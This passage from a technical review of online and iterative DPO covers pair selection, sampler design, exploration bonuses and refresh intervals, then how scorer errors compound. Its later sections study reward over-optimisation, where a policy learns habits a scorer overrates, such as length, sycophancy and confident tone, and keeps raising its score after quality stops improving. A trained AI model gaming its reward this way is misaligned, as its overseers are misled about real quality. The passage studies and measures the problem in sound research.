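Online DPO refreshes the generator after every update. Iterative DPO runs steps 2 to 4 on a whole round of prompts, often tens of thousands, and makes many updates before refreshing the generator. The reference model usually stays fixed at the starting policy, but some recipes replace it with the latest policy at each round, which resets every implicit margin to zero.

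### Which two responses?

The usual choice is best-versus-worst, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives expected values, in standard deviations, as $N$ grows, assuming the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution.

| Responses per prompt | Best, above the mean | Best minus worst | Best minus a random other | Best minus the worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
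| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 1.88 | 2.93 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 2.76 | 3.91 |

Drawing more samples gives a better chosen response, but the amount of sampling needed rises quickly. Going from 5 to 200 samples takes 40 times as much sampling and raises the quality of the best response by 1.6 standard deviations. Pairing the best response with the worst also lowers the quality of the rejected response by the same amount, but this may not help much, since Pan and colleagues found that worse rejected responses add little.

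Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this with four Llama and Mistral models on UltraFeedback prompts, using between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. With best-versus-worst pairs, AlpacaEval 2 win rates fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew. To find better pairs, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those with rewards closest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They then trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

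Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ did best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$, where both responses are good and the gap is small, gave only 34.63%. No pairing made any model worse than its starting point.

Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best results. The worst of 200 responses may also be obviously broken, such as cut off or in the wrong language, and a model learns little from preferring a good answer to that. They report that responses near $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ did no better than the worst one. But a normal distribution puts only about one response in 740 below $\mu-3\sigma$, so with 200 samples the response closest to either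 point will usually be the worst one.

Their practical rule chooses the best of all $N$ responses and rejects the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normal scores it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ about 11% of the time. The rule may therefore work because it keeps the rejected response ordinary, whatever its exact position. With this rule, results improved fairly steadily as the number of samples increased to 200, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

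The benefit looks small for the amount of sampling required. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% under the new rule and 42.0% under best-versus-worst. But an earlier paper by other researchers reported 48.2% for the same model with best-versus-worst pairs and only five samples. One pass over the UltraFeedback prompts requires about 320,000 responses at five samples each and over 25 million at 400. The finding is most useful to someone who already has many samples per prompt and must choose among them.

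It also fits the finding by Khaki and colleagues that best-versus-random pairs do about as well as best-versus-worst pairs. With only a few samples, the worst response is an ordinary poor answer, so it hardly matters which response is paired with the best one. The choice begins to matter when $N$ is large enough for the worst response to be an outlier.

### Choosing the pair that should help most

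Rules based on scores alone don't account for what the policy has already learned. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) presents GAP-DPO, which scores every possible pair by how much one DPO step on it should raise the expected utility of the model's responses. Utility is any external score $q$, such as how closely a text matches one user's writing.

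Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. An estimate from this pair alone puts the direction of steepest improvement in utility at $q_a g_a+q_b g_b$. A DPO step that prefers $a$ moves the parameters along $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g_a-g_b)$, where $z$ is the implicit margin. If both gradients have squared length $C$, the inner product of the two directions is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(q_a-q_b)\,\big(C-\langle g_a,g_b\rangle\big).$$

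Jin and colleagues assume that the gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the last factor is about the same for every pair. They choose the pair with the largest $\sigma(-\hat z)(q_a-q_b)$, the gradient weight times the utility gap, where $\hat z$ is the margin under an earlier or auxiliary model.

| Candidate pair | Utility gap | Margin | Gradient weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
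| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.15 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.132 |

Best-versus-worst selection would choose pair A, which the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, while GAP-DPO chooses pair C, which the model ranks incorrectly. If the utility score is wrong about pair C, then C is the worst pair to choose. Selecting pairs with negative margins from a fixed pool carries the same risk.

The assumption about gradients is convenient but risky because the overlap it neglects, $\langle g_a,g_b\rangle$, drives likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found that two responses to the same prompt often overlap a good deal. The paper that proposes the rule extends the argument in an appendix to gradients with limited overlap, but the rule doesn't measure the overlap.

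The experiments used Llama-2-7B and data from users with long writing histories. The model generated ten candidates per prompt, and the utility was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with what the user had written. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, multiplied by 100. The first column shows results for DICE, which pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, regardless of utility.

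| Task | DICE | Largest utility gap | Gap times gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 41.7 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Product reviews | 46.4 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| News headlines | 19.6 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| Book reviews | 33.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 |

Choosing the pair with the largest utility gap means pairing the best response with the worst, as scored by ROUGE, and this accounts for nearly all of the gain. The gradient weight added 1.3 points on headlines and at most 0.3 elsewhere. ROUGE was used both to select the training pairs and to measure the results, which favours both rules over DICE.

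### When every response gets the same score

An automatic checker marks an answer right or wrong, so a prompt produces a pair only if the sample contains at least one of each. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

| Probability of a correct answer | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 57% | 81% |
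| 1% or 99% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Very easy prompts waste as many samples as very hard ones, and the share of easy prompts grows as the model improves. The standard remedy is to sample more answers. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that this adds bad data for hard prompts, because an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to have passed by luck.

When a checker looks only at the final result, a larger share of the solutions it accepts are faulty on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose 2% of faulty solutions reach the correct result. If the model solves a problem properly half the time, about 2% of the accepted solutions are faulty. If it solves the problem properly 1% of the time, faulty solutions outnumber sound ones two to one. Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck accepted solutions, grouped by how many attempts the model had needed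 to produce both a pass and a fail. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected only 7 to 13% in the same check, so an automatic judge would have missed most of the faulty solutions.

Their method, PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), samples just two answers. If one is right and one is wrong, they form an ordinary pair, and if both are right, the prompt is skipped. If both are wrong, the method repairs one of them:

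1. Show the model the problem, its failed solution and the correct final answer, and ask it to find the error and write a corrected solution.
2. Remove the final answer from the corrected solution and have the model finish it again from the reasoning alone.
3. If it reaches the right answer, use the corrected solution as the chosen response and the failed one as the rejected response. Otherwise discard both.

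The second step guards against solutions that merely state the answer the model was shown. PACE generates at most three full solutions per prompt, compared with 16 for the method it aims to replace. The baseline in the experiments, DPO-R1, pairs a solution that passed the checker with a randomly chosen one that failed. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training, with the relative processing time per sample in brackets.

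| Model | Before training | DPO-R1, N = 2 | DPO-R1, N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 (0.8) | 20.7 (4.0) | 22.2 (0.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 (0.9) | 57.8 (5.2) | 57.5 (1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 (1.4) | 56.9 (7.2) | 57.6 (1.7) |

PACE matched the results of using 16 samples with about a fifth of the compute, but plain DPO-R1 with two samples nearly matched them too and used even less compute. PACE led the two-sample baseline by 0.5 to 0.9 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7. Repair nearly tripled the number of training pairs for the Qwen models but increased it by only 18% for Llama, perhaps because a weaker model can repair fewer of its own mistakes.

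It is less clear that large samples do harm. When Rao and colleagues gave every Llama run the same 5,000 pairs, DPO-R1 scored 21.3 or 21.4% at every $N$ from 2 to 16, and PACE scored 21.9%. The policy trained with 16 samples drifted over twice as far from the reference model as the one trained with two. Rao and colleagues attribute this to rare solutions that need a large change in the policy, but the policy trained with 16 samples also trained on three times as many pairs, which would increase the drift by itself.

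The case for PACE is stronger when the answer key contains errors. Rao and colleagues tested this by replacing 20% of the correct answers with "0". With 16 samples, the model found a solution that matched the false answer for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.9% for PACE. After four rounds, accuracy was 20.4% with PACE, 19.1% with DPO-R1 using 16 samples, and 12.7% with DPO-R1 using two samples.

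The model needs to see its own failed solution when producing the repair. When it saw only the correct answer, accuracy dropped from 22.2% to 18.0%, about where it was before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the repaired solutions alone gave 11.0%. The sentence embeddings of the two responses in a PACE pair have an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so displacement is a risk, though the paper doesn't examine it. The method also requires a known correct answer, which rules out most open-ended prompts.

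### Changing the sampling distribution

All of these rules choose among responses sampled from the policy in the ordinary way, but the sampling method can also be changed. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how the sampling method affects the speed of learning. Their theory covers a simplified model with a finite list of responses, a separate adjustable score for each one, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. They track the largest difference, over all pairs, between the true reward gap and the policy's implicit margin.

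If the sampler draws both responses uniformly from the list, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$, a bound that shrinks by a fixed share with each update. With the mixed sampler, the error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, a bound that roughly squares with each update. After five updates, the first bound is 0.07 and the second is about 0.0000002.

The mixed sampler makes the same correction as PILAF, drawing each pair with a frequency proportional to $1/\sigma'(m)$, where $\sigma'(m)$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's margin. Under uniform sampling, a step size that removes the whole error at a margin of 0 would remove only about 79% of it at a margin of 1, so no single step size suits every pair. The correction has a convenient form:

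$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(m)}=2+e^{m}+e^{-m}.$$

The 2 is the same for all pairs, so uniform sampling supplies it. The rest comes from drawing one response with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Shi and colleagues also use an example with three responses to prove that uniform sampling can't achieve the faster rate. When the gradients are noisy, as in real training, the mixed samplers quickly reduce the error to a small multiple of the noise, though the version based on implicit rewards uses an extra rejection step. Shi and colleagues don't determine how badly uniform sampling does with noisy gradients.

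Sampling uniformly from all possible texts is infeasible, so the practical version replaces the uniform distribution with the policy. Some pairs are sampled directly from the policy. The others are sampled by combining the token scores $h$ of the policy and the reference model, using $1.5h_\theta-0.5h_{\text{ref}}$ for one response and $0.5h_\theta+0.5h_{\text{ref}}$ for the other. PILAF's formulas give the same scores at $\beta=0.5$. The theory also supports using best-versus-worst pairs, because they approximate sampling one response with a bias toward high reward and the other with a bias toward low reward.

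After three rounds on two sets of prompts, the win rates over the reference model were as follows.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

The mixed sampler's lead over ordinary sampling from the policy was 2.4 points on the first set and 0.9 on the second, where its standard deviation over three seeds was 1.7. Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and determine the wins, and they acknowledge that they had not tested the models on public benchmarks. A gain of this size is plausible, but it is much smaller than the difference between the two theoretical rates.

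### Looking for responses the policy rarely writes

The fast rate depends on uniform sampling reaching every response. When pairs are sampled from the policy instead, a good response that the policy almost never writes may never enter a pair. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can keep online DPO from finding a good policy. In each round, their version of the algorithm samples a pair of responses from the current policy, then refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far. They construct a problem with only two possible responses and a reference model that gives the better one a tiny probability. For any number of rounds up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$, with constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces is at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective.

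The limit is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ allows the best policy to move far from the reference model, but sampling still starts from the reference model. The same result holds for iterative and offline DPO, so refreshing the generator more often does not solve the problem.

Their remedy, XPO, makes two changes. One response in each pair comes from the policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model, and the loss to be minimised gains the term

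$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

This exploration bonus lowers the probability of responses the reference model tends to write, whether or not they won their comparisons, which leaves more probability for other responses. This is a form of optimism. At the optimum, a response's implicit reward equals its true reward minus $V$, the best achievable value for that prompt. If the true reward is known, giving the response a lower probability is equivalent to assuming a higher $V$, and therefore that better responses exist elsewhere. Sampling from the policy then tests this assumption, by either finding better responses or producing new labels that correct the mistake.

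Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/T}$, ignoring factors that are logarithmic in $T$ or depend on the range of the rewards. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best single distribution would cover the responses of all those policies, whereas the coverage conditions for ordinary DPO concern how well the reference model covers them. In the two-response problem, an even split covers both responses, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however small $\beta$ is.

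The guarantee can be weak for language models because, without further assumptions, coverability can grow exponentially with the length of the response. The theorem also requires the exact minimum of the new loss at every round, and the bonus makes that loss harder to minimise, particularly when $\beta$ is small. A real network also may not spread the freed probability over promising new answers. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, it went to the model's most likely tokens. In a proof-of-concept experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched other DPO variants with much less preference data, which is encouraging but preliminary.

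### Keeping the chosen response fixed

Some methods sample only the rejected response from the model. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the chosen response comes from an existing set of good answers, and the model from the previous round writes the rejected one. The method needs no judge because it assumes the existing answer is better.

If the generator is always up to date, this nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen responses, by the theorem of Pan and colleagues mentioned earlier. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately

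$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of the chosen responses. The first term inside the brackets is the SFT loss. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05 beside it. On Open Assistant 2, this form of online DPO scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and plain SFT 18.7%, and on four other benchmarks the two methods differed by less than one point with either dataset. Generating fresh rejected responses throughout training is a lot of work for a mild penalty that one could add to SFT directly.

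SPIN refreshes the rejected responses once per round, so the equivalence is exact only at the start of each round. The policy then changes while the rejected responses stay fixed, and the loss pushes it away from what it used to write. With $\beta$ below 1, this can push the policy past the chosen distribution, as in the earlier example with three answers. Once the policy's responses match the chosen distribution, both sides of each pair come from the same distribution, and the policy has nothing left to learn from them.

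### How often to refresh the generator

When training uses each pair once, the refresh interval affects the time spent waiting but not the number of responses the generator must produce. A run of 1,000 updates with 64 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt needs 512,000 responses whether the generator changes after every update or every hundred updates.

Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 20. Fully online DPO has to alternate the two, so each update takes 80 seconds. Much of the hardware sits idle towards the end of each batch, waiting for the longest response. With a refresh every ten updates, the generator can produce ten batches together and wait for the slowest response only once. If that takes 300 seconds instead of 600, the average falls to 50 seconds per update. Separate machines can also generate the next batches while the policy trains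 on the current ones, though the pairs are then slightly older.

| Refresh | Age of the pairs | Practical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Every update (online) | None | Generation and training take turns; labels must be automatic and fast |
| Every $s$ updates (semi-online) | Up to $s-1$ updates | Large parallel batches; less waiting and copying of weights |
| Every round (iterative) | Up to a whole round | Generation, labelling and training can be separate jobs; people can do the labelling |
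| Never (offline) | The whole of training | One generation job; the pairs can serve several passes or several models |

Lanchantin and colleagues' results support the middle of this range, since refreshing every 10 to 100 updates kept most or all of the benefit of online training. But an interval counted in updates doesn't transfer well to another setup, because a hundred updates at a low learning rate may change the policy less than ten at a high one. The KL divergence between the generator and the current policy measures this change more directly. One can estimate it by storing each response's log-probability when the generator writes it, subtracting its log-probability under the current policy, and averaging the differences. The average should cover a random sample of responses, not just the chosen and rejected ones, which are extremes. One could then refresh the generator whenever the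 estimate passes a set limit.

Training on the same pairs more than once reduces the number of responses that must be generated. In the GAP-DPO experiments, Jin and colleagues compared a fixed set of pairs with a new set for every pass through the data and found no clear advantage for the new pairs on either of two tasks. This seems to conflict with the large gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found between offline and semi-online training, but the two setups differ in ways that probably matter. Jin and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used $\beta=1$, ten times the usual value, so their policy may have stayed close enough to the generator for the old pairs to remain relevant. They also measured word overlap with a user's text, which may not reflect the improvements that a judge rewards.

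## What goes wrong when a model keeps learning from its own pairs?

Refreshing the generator keeps the pairs close to the policy's current outputs, but it also creates a feedback loop. If the scorer (the reward model or judge) overrates some habit, the policy learns it, shows it more often, and earns more reward for it in the next round.

### A scorer that no longer fits the responses

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between the starting model's responses. After a few rounds, the policy writes differently, and the reward model scores its responses less accurately. Taking the best of $N$ responses makes the problem worse, because it favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

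Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with standard deviations $\tau$ and $s$. If $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the highest-scoring response has on average

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,M_N,\qquad \text{error}=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,M_N.$$

The table sets $\tau=1$ and compares a fresh scorer ($s=1$) with a stale one ($s=2$).

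| Responses per prompt | Winner's quality, fresh | Winner's error, fresh | Winner's quality, stale | Winner's error, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.23 | 4.91 |

The error in the winner's score grows with $N$, and under the stale scorer it accounts for four-fifths of the winner's apparent lead. But the winner's true quality still rises, and errors that vary at random from prompt to prompt tend to cancel over a large dataset. Most of the harm comes from errors tied to something the policy can learn, such as a confident tone. Those errors don't cancel, and the policy can keep raising its score through them after its answers have stopped improving, which is called reward over-optimisation.

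Measuring overoptimisation requires a stand-in for the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual one, a "gold" reward model that replaces human annotators and is much larger than the reward model being trained. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and reward models with 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then fitted a new reward model to the labels and trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

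In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. This was true even when the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs, as many as in the first round, so fresh comparisons helped without more data. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked better still. A sample of 1,000 pairs drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying more data.

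Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every design. The models were small and the KL penalty was very weak, so the collapse is probably more severe than in a normal run. Wolf and colleagues also used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but a stale reward model would mislabel pairs for online DPO in the same way.

### Responses that become too alike

Even a scorer whose accuracy never changes can become less useful, because training tends to make the policy's responses more similar. If the spread in true quality halves while the scoring errors stay the same size, errors again make up four-fifths of the winner's lead. For two random responses, the chance that the scorer ranks them correctly is

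$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\tau}{s},$$

which falls from 75% when quality and error have equal spreads to 65% when the quality spread is half as large and 58% when it is a quarter.

Pairs from a single model are similar even before the model starts learning from them. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured a similarity of 0.86 between chosen and rejected responses in pairs from Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback's own pairs. When the same reward model ranked the responses, the more similar pairs produced the better model, with a length-controlled win rate of 23.7% on AlpacaEval 2 against 20.8%. High similarity is therefore not a fault in itself, as long as enough contrast remains in later rounds.

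Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds in which it judged its own responses. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two grew closer. The paper proves that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between those representations, so if that distance goes to zero, the DPO update does too.

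Their main remedy keeps the starting model as a source of rejected responses. The current model and the starting model each generate seven responses to a prompt. The best of the current model's seven becomes the chosen response, and the worst of all fourteen becomes the rejected one. The table compares this method with ordinary self-judged training, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

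| Round | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | AlpacaEval 2, old rejected responses | Arena-Hard, ordinary | Arena-Hard, old rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 25.7 | 8.8 | 13.4 |

The lead over ordinary training on AlpacaEval 2 grew from one point to seven by the third round, as expected if the ordinary pairs were losing contrast. But ordinary training still gained 2.4 points in its last round, so its updates had weakened but not disappeared.

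Pan and colleagues found that worse rejected responses added only about one point, which seems to conflict with this result, but their pairs already had wide gaps. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, widening the gap helped until it reached about half a point on a five-point scale. Self-judged pairs from late in training may well have smaller gaps than that.

### When the policy is also the judge

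A frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed using the policy as the judge, hoping that training would improve both its answers and its judgements. The model writes several responses, scores them in reply to a judging prompt, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. After three rounds, their Llama 2 70B model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard at the time. They report that it also became a better judge.

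In later experiments with smaller models, the gains eventually shrank or reversed. In a self-rewarding run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reported in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the length-controlled win rate started at 22.9% and reached 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5% in successive rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judged Llama-3-8B model fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. Pairs ranked by implicit reward also led to a drop in the third round. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts every round may be the cause, but doesn't test this.

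An outside judge helps only if it is good enough. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model, AutoJ's 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results and its 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. In a single-round comparison by Shen and colleagues, Mistral-7B reached 21.0% with its own judgements, 20.5% with those of the larger Mixtral model and 23.9% with those of PairRM, a dedicated reward model. *Meta-Rewarding* instead trains the judge by having the model assess its own judgements and learn from pairs of them. Shen and colleagues list its result as 39.4%, about four points above self-rewarding, but the method adds no information from outside the model.

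*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, and the reference model moves to the current policy each round. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. With two possible answers, this happens:

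| Round | Leading answer | Other answer | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 7% |

With no outside labels, accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if the leading answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 4% if the other answer is correct. In either case, as the model becomes more certain, it gradually stops producing the samples needed to form a pair.

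Majority voting has the same weakness. For questions without an answer key, the model can sample many solutions, treat the most common final answer as correct, and prefer solutions that reach it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking more samples corrects only errors caused by chance in sampling. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among five samples is then right 68% of the time, and a vote among 31 about 87% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, adding samples lowers the vote's accuracy, from 32% with five samples to 13% with 31.

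They observed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions from the 2025 AIME. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and as training continued, agreement among the samples approached 100% while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rise in agreement is more informative than the small drop in accuracy, because someone without an answer key might have mistaken it for progress. On MATH500, where more of the majority answers were right, their method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 40.3% to 58.4%.

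Part of that method guards against later votes overturning earlier ones. Once all the samples for a question agree, the method stores them. If a later vote gives a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead of the new pairs. Without this step, the MATH500 score was 56.3%. The stored solutions preserve an earlier consensus even if it is wrong, so they can't correct an error that all the samples share.

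### Small biases that add up

A scorer's slight preference for length is hard to notice in one round of pairs, but its effect compounds over rounds. Suppose the score is quality plus 0.3 times length, where the two are independent and measured in standard deviations. The best of five responses is then on average a third of a standard deviation longer than the average response. If the standard deviation of length stays at a quarter of the average length, and each round of training moves the model's average length to that of the chosen responses, answers grow by about 8% per round. They are 38% longer after four rounds and more than twice as long after ten.

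In the *Temporal Self-Rewarding* experiments, four rounds of ordinary self-judged training lengthened the average AlpacaEval answer by 42%, from 1,324 to 1,882 characters. Some of the added text may have been useful. But in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the self-rewarding run with a length control lengthened answers by only 6% over four rounds. Its length-controlled win rate still rose by more than 12 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on longer answers.

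Shen and colleagues also found that repeated rounds made the length problem worse. To counter this, they multiplied the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses by $1+\alpha$ in the loss, with $\alpha>0$. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so pairs with a longer chosen response tend to get less weight. Trained with this loss and an added SFT term, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8%, with answers averaging 2,066 characters.

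Controlling length leaves other biases in place. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and biases towards particular models' styles and the order of the answers. A simple linear correction inside the reward model reduced some of these problems but not others. In the examples in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 were longer and had more bold text and more paragraphs after DPO on labels from an uncorrected reward model. With a corrected reward model, the Gemma answer grew from five paragraphs to six and the Llama answer kept the same number.

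### Should the reference model move?

Each new round can keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest checkpoint. Suppose the scorer's reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference, every round has the same target, $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ after rescaling, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With a moving reference, the factors multiply, and after $T$ rounds the policy is

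$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So $T$ rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. For example, two responses might start out equally likely, with rewards that differ by 1. At $\beta=1$, the higher-scored response gets 73% of their combined probability in every round if the reference is fixed, but 73, 88, 95 and 98% over four rounds if the reference moves. If the difference in reward is a scoring error, the moving reference amplifies it just as much. Real training rounds usually stop short of the optimum, which slows the drift in both cases.

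A moving reference has advantages too. Each update resets the implicit margins to zero, so pairs that had lost their weight count fully again. Updating also keeps the policy close to the reference, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that DPO's built-in restraint works like a KL penalty there. But this restraint limits only how far the policy moves in one round. The total drift has no limit unless someone also measures the divergence from the original model.

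Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how far such drift can go. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO. The latest checkpoint generated every chosen response and the original model every rejected one, so no judge was needed to rank them. When each cycle continued from the latest checkpoint and used it as the reference, the traits usually persisted or grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its trait grew at first but stopped growing after the second cycle.

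Restarting changed both the initial weights and the reference model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment does show that drift can be hard to detect. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, and responses at first became more varied, so a check for lost diversity would have missed the problem.

These pairs, with the latest model's response chosen over the original model's, closely resemble those Wang and colleagues use to preserve contrast. Old rejected responses widen the quality gap, but also every other difference that has built up since training began. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, the scores should favour changes that improve the answers, but the full method, which also takes chosen responses from a temporary further-trained model, produced answers averaging 2,063 characters after two rounds, versus 1,789 for ordinary self-rewarding. Old rejected responses are therefore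 safer to use with controls for length and other known biases.

Wolf and colleagues also found restarting to be the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but badly over-optimised runs didn't recover. Restarting discards the computation spent on earlier policies and limits how far training can go, but it keeps the labels, which can still be used to train the next reward model.

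### Old data and early stopping

| Remedy | Extra cost per round | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the reward model | New labels on the latest responses | Biases shared by the people or judge who supply the labels |
| Mix in fixed-pool pairs | Very little, since the labels exist | The pairs become less relevant as the policy changes |
| Keep old rejected responses | More sampling and scoring | Biases in the scorer, which the wider contrast can magnify |
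| Stop on an independent test | One evaluation | The cause of the decline |

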